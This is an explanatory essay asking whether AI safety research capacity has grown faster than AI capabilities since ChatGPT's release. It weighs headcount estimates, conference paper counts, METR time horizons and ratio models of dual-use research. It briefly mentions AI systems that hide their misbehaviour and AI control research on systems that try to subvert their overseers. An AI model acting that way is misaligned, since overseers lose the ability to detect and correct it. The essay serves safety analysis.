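# Comparing growth in AI safety capacity with growth in AI capabilities

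## What is being compared, and why did ChatGPT's release raise the question?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent AI from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against the intentions of its developers and users. The field is small compared with the industry that makes AI more capable. Events that bring people and money into AI safety often speed up AI development too, which makes it hard to tell whether they leave the world safer. The release of ChatGPT is the clearest example.

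OpenAI quietly released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), describes a research preview running on the language model GPT-3.5, with little on the page but an input box. The chatbot had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. Investment in AI rose steeply afterwards, and politicians took notice. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's safety practices to a Senate subcommittee (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). The AI safety field also gained researchers and funding over this period.

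People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether ChatGPT's release did harm or good. Some think it did harm because it drew money and talent into building stronger systems, which left less time to make them safe. Others think it did good because it increased the effort to make them safe. If both effects are real, what matters is which was bigger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a simple reason to think that faster AI development does harm. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If AI development runs twice as fast, each generation of systems stays current for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before something stronger replaces it. They make less safety progress at every level of capability, and less in total by the time any given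 level arrives. The argument assumes that all else is equal, which defenders of ChatGPT's release deny on the grounds that more people were doing safety work after November 2022.

### The terms

Safety capacity means the people, money, computing power and AI labour available for work on making AI safe. AI labour is included because AI systems already do much of the programming in AI research. Capabilities means what AI systems can do, along with the research and investment that extend it. A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a particular level of capability, and is only meaningful if it specifies that level. Someone who expects expert-level programming in one year and AGI in eight has two timelines.

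The most important level here is the capability threshold, the level by which safety researchers must have finished a given amount of work. A toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take up, shows where such a threshold comes from. A developer has a *safety range*, the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and a *capability frontier*, the level it has reached. Safety research raises the range, and capabilities research raises the frontier. The developer's AI is safe if and only if the range is above the frontier. When the frontier is about to overtake the range, the developer's only remaining remedy is what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means stopping, slowing or steering development until safety research catches up.

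AI companies use "threshold" somewhat differently, to mean a gate that developers may pass only once their safety work is ready. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. If such gates held everywhere, a shorter timeline would do little damage, since developers at the frontier would have to wait for the safety work. The time lost to ChatGPT's release matters to the extent that the gates fail, and there is reason to think they may. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competition between developers weakens restraint just when it is needed.

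### Inputs and outputs

Researchers, money and computing power are inputs, while solved problems and safer systems are outputs. Safety capacity, as defined above, covers only inputs, but "capabilities" covers both what AI systems can do and the spending that gets them there, so comparisons can easily mix inputs with outputs. For example, suppose the number of safety researchers has tripled while AI models have only doubled their test scores. This compares an input with an output, so it doesn't show whether safety is catching up, even though it sounds like good news for safety.

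In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between oversight capacity and the oversight achieved. Oversight means that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight capacity includes expertise, human labour and monitoring tools. An organisation can have plenty of capacity and still achieve little oversight, because using it costs money or because managers neglect it. Companies may also fail to provide the resources they announce. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke this promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. If those reports are right, an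 estimate of safety capacity based on 2023 press releases would have included computing power the team never received.

Chan and colleagues also consider progress harder to measure in safety than in capabilities. For capabilities, they suggest tracking the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If the requirement halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. For safety, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make it difficult to tell whether there is any improvement at all. It is fairer to use the same measure for both sides than to compare the number of safety researchers with capabilities benchmark scores. Chan and colleagues propose two ways to do this: testing AI systems on safety and capabilities research tasks to see where performance improves faster, and asking safety teams and pre-training teams (the groups that train the base models) how much AI speeds up their work.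 Both methods measure research productivity, though, and a productive safety team may still not have solved the problem it works on.

Comparing safety outputs with capability outputs is also difficult, because the test scores for the two share no unit. *R²AI* (2025) reports that leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, score much higher on capability tests than on safety tests, and takes this as evidence that safety has lagged far behind. It applies Shanghai AI Lab's "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should rise together along a diagonal. However, rescaling either test would move the models closer to the diagonal or further from it, even though the models hadn't changed.

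Speed is hard to interpret too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions that people often run together. In a timing mismatch, the interval between consequential capability changes is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond to it. This need not mean that control is falling behind, since existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour. The gap between capability and control widens only when

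d*C*(AI)/d*t* > d*C*(control)/d*t*,

that is, when capability grows by more per year than control does. To check that inequality one would need to measure both quantities on the same scale, and no such scale exists. Much of the argument about ChatGPT therefore runs on inputs, with a further assumption, often unstated, about how inputs turn into results.

### What the release caused

The AI safety field was growing and AI was improving before ChatGPT, so the release did not cause all of the growth in safety work or all of the progress in AI since 2022. The comparison should include only how much the release increased safety work and how much it sped up AI progress, relative to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it.

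One has to measure the release's effects on safety and capabilities against the same alternative world, in which OpenAI did not release ChatGPT. A defender of the release may credit it with everyone who joined the safety field in 2023, but say it hardly affected timelines because another company would have launched a similar chatbot within months. That chatbot would presumably have drawn people into safety too, a few months later. Critics can make the opposite mistake and blame OpenAI for all the investment that followed, while assuming that the growth in safety work was coming anyway. Accounting for a rival's launch need not reduce the two effects by the same amount, because that launch might have attracted the same investors but fewer worried researchers, or the reverse.

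In its simplest form the account is a subtraction:

net gain = extra safety work in the years that remain − safety work that the lost years would have held.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the release 100 people would have worked on safety for the 15 years until AI reached the threshold, for a total of 1,500 researcher-years. If the release brings the threshold forward to year 12, the same 100 people have only 1,200 researcher-years, and the field must be 25% larger throughout to make up the difference. Suppose instead that the field would have started with 100 people and grown by 20% a year even without the release. It would then have done about 7,200 researcher-years of work over the 15 years, with about 3,250 of them, or 45%, in the last three. To break even, the release would have to make the field about 82% larger in each of the remaining 12 years. Losing the same amount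 of time removes a larger share of the work in a growing field, because the lost years are the ones in which the field would have been largest.

The sum's most debatable assumption is that every researcher-year is equally valuable. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models by studying the weak ones of the time. In his view, an extra year or two now, spent on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend), could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, and if ChatGPT's release mainly hurried the world through the period of weak models, then the lost time mattered little. Because his company competes in building these systems, Amodei has an interest in the view that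 earlier speed did little harm, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to any decision to slow down, so the question still matters. In November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI systems helping with the research. People who disagree this much about how long the safety work will take will also disagree about how much losing a year after 2022 mattered.

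### Differential technological development

The idea behind all these comparisons is twenty years older than ChatGPT. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *differential technological development* in a 2002 paper on existential risks (risks to the survival or long-term potential of humanity). Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and goes through it line by line. Bostrom argues that if a technology has large commercial potential, governments probably cannot stop every company and country from developing it, and with something like a self-replicating weapon a single breach could be fatal. But governments have some influence over how fast and in what order technologies arrive, so they should try to hold back the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of the others. In biotechnology,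 for example, vaccines and diagnostics should come ahead of biological weapons. If a development helps attack and defence equally, Bostrom counts it as neutral for security unless it comes from a country one considers responsible.

Later writers extended the idea beyond technology. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress" because a good outcome from advanced AI may also depend on solving problems in philosophy and decision theory. They want work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any other kind. Safety research would then have to both progress faster and finish first, and if it starts far enough behind, it could easily do the first without the second. Convergence Analysis prefers the wider term *differential progress*, which means advancing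 any risk-reducing development relative to risk-increasing ones.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated the idea for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development*, posted seven weeks before ChatGPT appeared. They model the approach on climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies so that these arrive sooner relative to polluting ones. They name defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes as candidates for the same treatment. The approach is useful only if somebody can foresee or identify what a technology will do and somebody can change its timing. The paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable". The first version proposed a "responsible innovation principle", while the December 2023 version is slightly less ambitious and offers a "consideration", one way among others of generating options.

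Nielsen doubts that anyone can meet the condition about foresight. It is unclear, for example, whether a missile shield is defensive, because it protects a country from attack but also makes that country safer from retaliation and so perhaps readier to strike first. He finds similar ambiguities in brain-computer interfaces, geoengineering and even vaccines, and reports that well-informed people often call the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other risks such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence that way. He does not reject the concept, but he wants independent and varied judges to re-evaluate regularly whether a line of work reduces risk.

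ChatGPT shows the difficulty. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training steers the model towards what they prefer. *R²AI* lists RLHF among the standard methods for making AI safe, yet it also helped to make ChatGPT a product that 100 million people wanted to use. Bostrom's advice suits a funder who has to choose between a safety project and a capabilities project, but ChatGPT's release was a single act with large effects on both safety and capabilities. Judging it means estimating each effect and subtracting one from the other.

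The result of that subtraction depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether safety only needs to progress faster than capabilities, or whether researchers must complete a fixed amount of work before the threshold. The second is whether alignment research needs calendar time that extra people cannot replace, or needs capable systems to study, in which case getting those systems early partly helps. The third is how much one more researcher adds to a field that has already grown fast. The fourth is how much safety research itself speeds up capabilities, as RLHF seems to have done.

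## How fast have safety capacity and AI capabilities grown?

The worked example in the previous section used invented numbers. Real data exist on the number of people working in AI safety, the number of papers about it, and what AI systems can do, but each series has flaws large enough to change the answer. Data on money and computing power are much sparser.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025 (two people working half-time count as one). Technical research grew from 300 to 600, and non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. These estimates imply compound annual growth of 26% for technical staff and 40% for the whole field.

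McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025, which give lower growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff, 24% for technical organisations and roughly 30% for the non-technical side. The last figure is odd because it comes from a straight line, whose percentage growth rate falls over time.

The fitted rates are low partly because of how the dataset estimates past staff numbers. McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at its current staff. He then used that number for every year since the organisation's founding. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the dataset today, so it also has 30 in 2010, the year it started. A reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such work anywhere, while the dataset has about 50 for that year. McAleese's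 2022 version had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The new assumption raises the estimates for early years and so lowers the growth rate.

The simple 2022-to-2025 comparison also has a problem because the two counts use different lists of organisations. Some of the apparent growth comes from McAleese later finding groups that already existed in 2022. His published tables give founding dates, so one can use the 2025 list to estimate staff numbers for 2022.

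| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, each count as made at the time | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical, 2025 list carried back | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical, each count as made at the time | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Non-technical, 2025 list carried back | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| Both, each count as made at the time | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Both, 2025 list carried back | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

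The 17% estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes the older organisations had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025 and so misses all their hiring. The 40% estimate is probably too high, because the later list is longer. The non-technical figures differ most between the two estimates. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 non-technical people on the 2025 list, so much of the apparent fivefold growth came either from their hiring or from omissions in the 2022 count, and the dataset can't separate the two.

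Both versions leave many people out. McAleese counts staff at organisations that focus on AI safety, but only full-time safety teams at the big laboratories, which gives Anthropic 40 technical people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. University researchers who work on safety without using the label are missing, as are most Chinese groups. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety articles, with Tsinghua fifth, but McAleese's technical list has no entry for Carnegie Mellon or Tsinghua. (ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* notes that ETO's data also omit articles without an English title or abstract.) Some entries overcount. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has 25 people on the non-technical list, though perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns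 the risks of advanced AI. One reader noticed that every revision of the historical figures had been upwards, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low.

An undercount does no harm to a growth rate if the missing share stays constant. It probably hasn't, as the publication record shows.

### Papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the main machine-learning conferences, and the number of safety papers they accept has risen much faster than McAleese's headcount.

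| Year | Papers on AI safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers to sort them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The people who built the dataset revised the instructions until the results looked fair to them, and published the rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper so that anyone can check a classification. They accept that the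 boundaries between the classes are fuzzy. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) is the largest subfield with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, though paper counts don't show whether the research makes AI safer.

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew 15.5-fold, or about 150% a year, while all other accepted papers grew by about 32% a year. McAleese's technical headcount only doubled over the same period. A second pass over the full texts suggests that most of the growth in safety papers came from researchers outside the organisations McAleese counts, which is more plausible than each safety researcher becoming almost eight times as prolific. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers available in full (16%) did. McAleese's figures therefore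 leave out a growing share of the work.

Counting conference papers also misses some work, because much safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers or blog posts. AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, accounts for nine conference papers in eight years. Yet it is the stated focus of Redwood Research, a well-known safety group with ten people on McAleese's list.

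The headcount also understates the supply of newcomers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number McAleese found working in the entire field a year earlier. Many won't find a job in the field, and how much the rest will add depends on whether they are as productive as the people already working there.

### Money and laboratory staff

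AI companies publish little about how they divide money, staff and computing power between safety and capabilities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to infer the division from the companies' publications, which it classified using Google's Gemini model. Readers objected that the analysis seemed to have missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, which would make Anthropic look less concerned with safety than it is. Their more serious objection was that no laboratory publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. Safety can therefore make up a far larger share of a company's publications than of its research, and a company could raise the published share simply by publishing less of its capabilities work.

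The acknowledgements in the conference papers give a rough idea of who funds safety work outside the companies. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. A field that depends this heavily on one donor can grow or shrink with that donor's plans, regardless of what happens in AI.

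For comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), McAleese's 1,100 people cost $330 million a year, and $81 billion would pay them for about 245 years. Anthropic will spend some of the money on safety and some on things that are neither safety nor capabilities research, but the gap is so wide that the exact split hardly matters when comparing levels. This comparison doesn't measure growth, which would require the same figure for several years.

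The clearest recent change in how a laboratory uses its staff is also at Anthropic, which plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Amodei announced this along with the delay in training, as part of a package of measures he describes as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. A hundred people is two and a half times McAleese's 2025 figure for Anthropic's technical safety staff, and a sixth of his worldwide total.

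ChatGPT's release brought people into safety by making AI famous, but that fame also brought people and money into capabilities. Transferring existing staff to safety avoids this side effect, and it also slows capabilities work if the engineers come from capabilities teams. Suppose a company has 1,000 people on capabilities and 100 on safety. Hiring 100 more for safety changes the ratio from 10:1 to 5:1, while transferring 100 from capabilities changes it to 4.5:1. Most of the change comes from enlarging the safety team, because the capabilities team shrinks by only a tenth. Transfers can also happen within weeks, so a count of people who already call themselves safety researchers understates how much safety capacity a company could find, though the company can move people back just as quickly.

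### Capabilities

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

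The horizon has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that it had fallen to about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At these rates, the horizon multiplies each year by roughly 3.3, 3.9, 6.5 and 10, respectively. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

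*METR Time Horizons* had already reported tenfold yearly growth after an earlier revision of METR's tasks. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) took up too large a share of computing budgets to keep growing as fast. This slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times and including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change of 10% either way from 3.6 months would put growth between 8-fold and 13-fold a year, compared with the tenfold estimate. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler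 could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different weakness. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on growth rates from the years when the best models' horizons were rising through the lower range. It does not explain away the recent acceleration, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

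The strongest criticism concerns how well the horizon reflects work outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The comparison does not refute the 3.6-month figure, because it uses a stricter success rate than METR's headline result and relies on estimates rather than direct METR measurements. It does suggest that progress is slower on messy real work than on tasks with clear answers.

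A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous best.

The most direct estimate of acceleration inside a company is based on the same index. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers think AI itself caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this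 properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As ABC News reports, the estimate also covers only "well specified tasks", so Naam's point applies here too.

### Why the obvious comparison fails

At current rates, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year and the number of technical safety researchers grows about 1.3-fold. Over three years, the time horizon would grow a thousandfold and the number of researchers about twofold. The ratio between these growth factors, about 500, doesn't necessarily measure how far safety is falling behind.

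But headcount doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the horizon for safety to keep up, because the horizon measures an output, not an input like headcount.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of scale. The Epoch index rose 14 points, from 160 to 174, an improvement of 9%. By that measure, AI progressed more slowly than the safety field, which grew by at least 17% a year. On another scale, much the same models became ten times better over much the same period.

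### Comparing inputs with inputs

The fairest comparison possible with the available data is between growth in the safety workforce and growth in the capabilities workforce. One reader of McAleese's post noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled in size, that new companies had entered the field, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had been doubling about every two years. From this he guessed that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40% a year. This rough estimate fits the 32% yearly growth in conference papers on topics other than safety.

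Assuming the capabilities workforce grew by 35% a year, the number of safety staff per capabilities researcher rose by about 12% between 2022 and 2025 using the safety count that grew by 40% a year, but fell by about 35% using the one that grew by 17%. It is therefore unclear whether the ratio rose or fell. Either count rules out the thousandfold divergence, because the two workforces grew at broadly similar rates, though from very different starting points.

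Paper counts are more encouraging, with safety's share at the three conferences rising sixfold from 2022 to 2025. But company secrecy distorts this comparison, because safety's share rises if companies stop publishing capabilities work and keep publishing safety work, even if nobody changes jobs. The true change in effort probably lies between the headcount figure, which misses newcomers from outside the field, and the paper figure, which misses companies' unpublished capabilities work.

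Both measures leave out AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that better models have greatly increased the quality-adjusted research labour going into AI development. He takes METR's finding as a sign that this labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power, though he thinks such a shortage could still come. He attributes some of the acceleration to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than to greater effort.

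Safety researchers can use AI labour too. If it doubled the productivity of both groups, headcounts would understate the effort on each side but would still be a fair guide to relative effort. If capabilities teams get most of the computing power needed to run the AI researchers, the true ratio is worse for safety than the headcount ratio. It could also be worse if capabilities research has more well-specified tasks, because AI helps most with those.

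### Did the trend change after ChatGPT?

McAleese dates the acceleration in technical AI safety's growth to around 2020, too early for ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to have caused it. Non-technical growth accelerated around 2023, which is consistent with ChatGPT having drawn people into the field.

His staff series can't show when hiring changed, though, because it counts each organisation at full size from its founding year. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers, for example, appear in 2021. Counted this way, technical staff grew by 58% a year from 2020 to 2022 but by only 23% a year from 2022 to 2024, which would mean that growth slowed after ChatGPT's release.

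Founding dates are more useful because they don't depend on guesses about staff. McAleese's technical table lists 9 organisations founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. That is 23 in the two years up to ChatGPT's release and 25 in the two years after it, almost no change. Over the same periods, the number of new non-technical organisations rose from 6 to 18. The new ones include three government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office, which is consistent with politicians paying more attention to AI. The tables may omit small groups that started and closed before 2025, and so undercount the earlier years, but that is unlikely to explain why non-technical foundings tripled while technical ones barely changed.

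The conference papers show the clearest break. Safety's share grew by 42% a year from 2019 to 2022. At that rate it would have reached 2.8% in 2025, but it reached 6.1%. The 2019 starting point is unreliable because there were only nine safety papers that year, but starting from 2020 makes the break larger, since the earlier trend would then have reached only 1.5% in 2025. The timing also fits, as the biggest jump, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024, the first year in which all three conferences chose from papers submitted after ChatGPT came out.

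The release may not explain all of that jump. Subfields such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) need capable language models to work on, and several became available in 2023. Some of the authors would have started working on such models even if OpenAI had never released a chatbot. The data suggest that governments and outside researchers responded strongly to the release, while specialist technical groups kept forming at the same pace as before.

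Capabilities growth also sped up, but later. METR's doubling time was still around seven months until 2024, and most of the acceleration came in 2025 and 2026. Money that investors committed in 2023 would have taken a year or two to become data centres and trained models, so the delay is consistent with ChatGPT's release having caused part of the acceleration. It is equally consistent with reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research having caused it, and those might have arrived at about the same time without the release.

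## Is it enough for safety to grow faster than capabilities?

The growth figures do not show whether safety work is catching up with capabilities. Even if it is, that may not be enough, because researchers also have to finish that work before AI reaches the threshold. A simple model shows what "faster" would have to mean for them to finish in time.

### The ratio rule

Suppose that the capability threshold lies a distance *D* beyond today's AI, that capabilities advance by *c* units a year, and that researchers complete *s* units of safety work a year. AI reaches the threshold in *D*/*c* years, and by then researchers have done

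safety work done = *s* × *D*/*c*.

For a given *D*, only the ratio *s*/*c* matters. If both rates double, researchers have half as long but do twice as much each year, so the total stays the same. If the threshold requires *R* units of safety work, researchers finish in time when *s*/*c* is at least *R*/*D*.

Suppose AI capabilities are 1,000 units short of a threshold and advance by 50 units a year, while safety work advances by 5. AI reaches the threshold in 20 years, by which time researchers have done 100 units of safety work. If 100 units are required, they finish just in time. Now suppose some event speeds up capabilities by 20%, to 60 units a year, and safety work by 40%, to 7. AI then reaches the threshold in 16.7 years, 3.3 years sooner, but the event still helps because researchers have done 117 units of safety work by then. If it had sped up safety work by only 15%, they would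 have done 96 units, which is too few.

Capabilities advance about ten times as fast as safety throughout this example, but that ratio is meaningless because the units are arbitrary. So "faster" has to mean that safety work speeds up by a larger percentage than capabilities do.

The rule assumes that both rates are constant, that any unit of safety work can replace any other, and that the requirement at the threshold is fixed. The second assumption is doubtful. If the 100 units must include 50 on interpretability and 50 on theory, then 90 on interpretability and 27 on theory are not enough, although they add up to 117. The sum also counts work twice when two teams solve the same problem. Some of the work may also need calendar time that extra people cannot replace.

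### Projects that advance both

Much research advances safety and capabilities together. Suppose a project adds *a* units of safety work and *k* units of capabilities. It brings the threshold closer by *k*/*c* years, in which the rest of the field would have done *s* × *k*/*c* units of safety work. The net effect on safety work done by the threshold is

*a* − *k* × *s*/*c*,

which is positive only if *a*/*k*, the project's own ratio, is higher than *s*/*c*, the average for the rest of the field.

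A project helps if its ratio of safety work to capabilities work is above the field's average. This differs from asking whether it advances safety more than capabilities, which is how people sometimes defend a project. In the example above, the field averages 0.1 units of safety work per unit of capabilities. A project that adds 1 unit of safety work and 5 of capabilities shortens the time available by a tenth of a year, in which the field would have done half a unit of safety work. The project therefore helps on balance, even though it advances capabilities more than safety. In a field that averaged 3 units of safety work per unit of capabilities, a project that produced 2 to 1 would do harm. Comparing a project with the average also avoids the need for a common unit, because the project helps if it is worth more weeks of the field's normal safety progress than of its normal capabilities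 progress.

A 2023 forum post, *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, applies this kind of reasoning to RLHF. It accepts that RLHF advances both alignment and capabilities, but objects that it advances alignment too little for the acceleration it causes. RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product, but much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

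This affects what belongs in *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique adds 10 units of safety work and 30 of capabilities. Its ratio is 0.33, well above an average of 0.1. But if only 2 of the 10 units help to meet the requirement at the threshold, the ratio falls to 0.07 and the technique does harm. The average must also leave out irrelevant safety work. Two people can therefore agree about everything RLHF did and still disagree about its ratio, because they have different dangers in mind.

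The post also predicts that people who join an AI company to work on alignment will misuse the idea. They will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a ratio "just barely good enough that they can tell a positive story about it". Even when that story is true, the formula shows that a project with a ratio just above the average has a net effect close to zero. Since people tend to overestimate the safety value of their own work, many projects that seem to be just above the average are probably below it.

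A good ratio doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. *My simple model for alignment vs capability* counts the "paths" to alignment and to capabilities that a research agenda opens up. It distinguishes the agenda with the highest ratio of alignment to capabilities paths, which is the least risky, from the one with the most alignment paths, which is the most productive. Suppose a small agenda produces 2 units of safety work and 1 of capabilities, while a large one produces 20 and 15. The small agenda has the better ratio, but if the field's average ratio of safety to capabilities is 0.1, it adds only 1.9 units of safety on balance, compared with 18.5 for the large one. The small agenda adds more only if the average is above about 1.3. A funder who ranked projects by ratio alone would end up with projects that do little to advance capabilities but also contribute little to safety.

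### Which ratio should a project beat?

How demanding the test is depends on the average, and estimates of the average depend on who is counted. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counts about 300 technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, or roughly 1 to 300. If progress were proportional to headcount, a project that spent 1% of its effort on safety would easily beat that average. But the same post counts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400, or 1 to 57, and the 1% project would fall short of that. The company figure is probably the better guide, because *c* measures how fast the leading systems approach the threshold, and most of the 100,000 have little influence on that. Even so, the standard is low enough that almost any project with a serious safety component would pass.

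In 2015 Gooen and Shovelain proposed a much stricter test in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", an older term for advanced AI with values that people would favour.) They compare a project's ratio of safety to capabilities research with the ratio needed for the work that remains. If the world still needs 2,000 units of safety research and is 20 units of capabilities research away from AGI, then research from now on has to average 100 units of safety to 1 of capabilities, which they call the friendliness ratio. A paper with 20 units of safety research and 1 of capabilities makes the problem worse by this standard. After its publication the world needs 1,980 units of safety research in the next 19 units of capabilities research, so everyone else has to average about 104 to 1.

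They invert the ratio to get a limit on "leakage", the amount of capabilities research a project releases per unit of safety research. With 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capabilities research remaining, the limit is 0.1. Of three imaginary projects, a mathematics paper (0.09) and technical advocacy for safety (0.07) stay within the limit. A simulation of a rat's brain (0.17) exceeds it and so does harm, even though it yields six times as much safety research as capabilities research.

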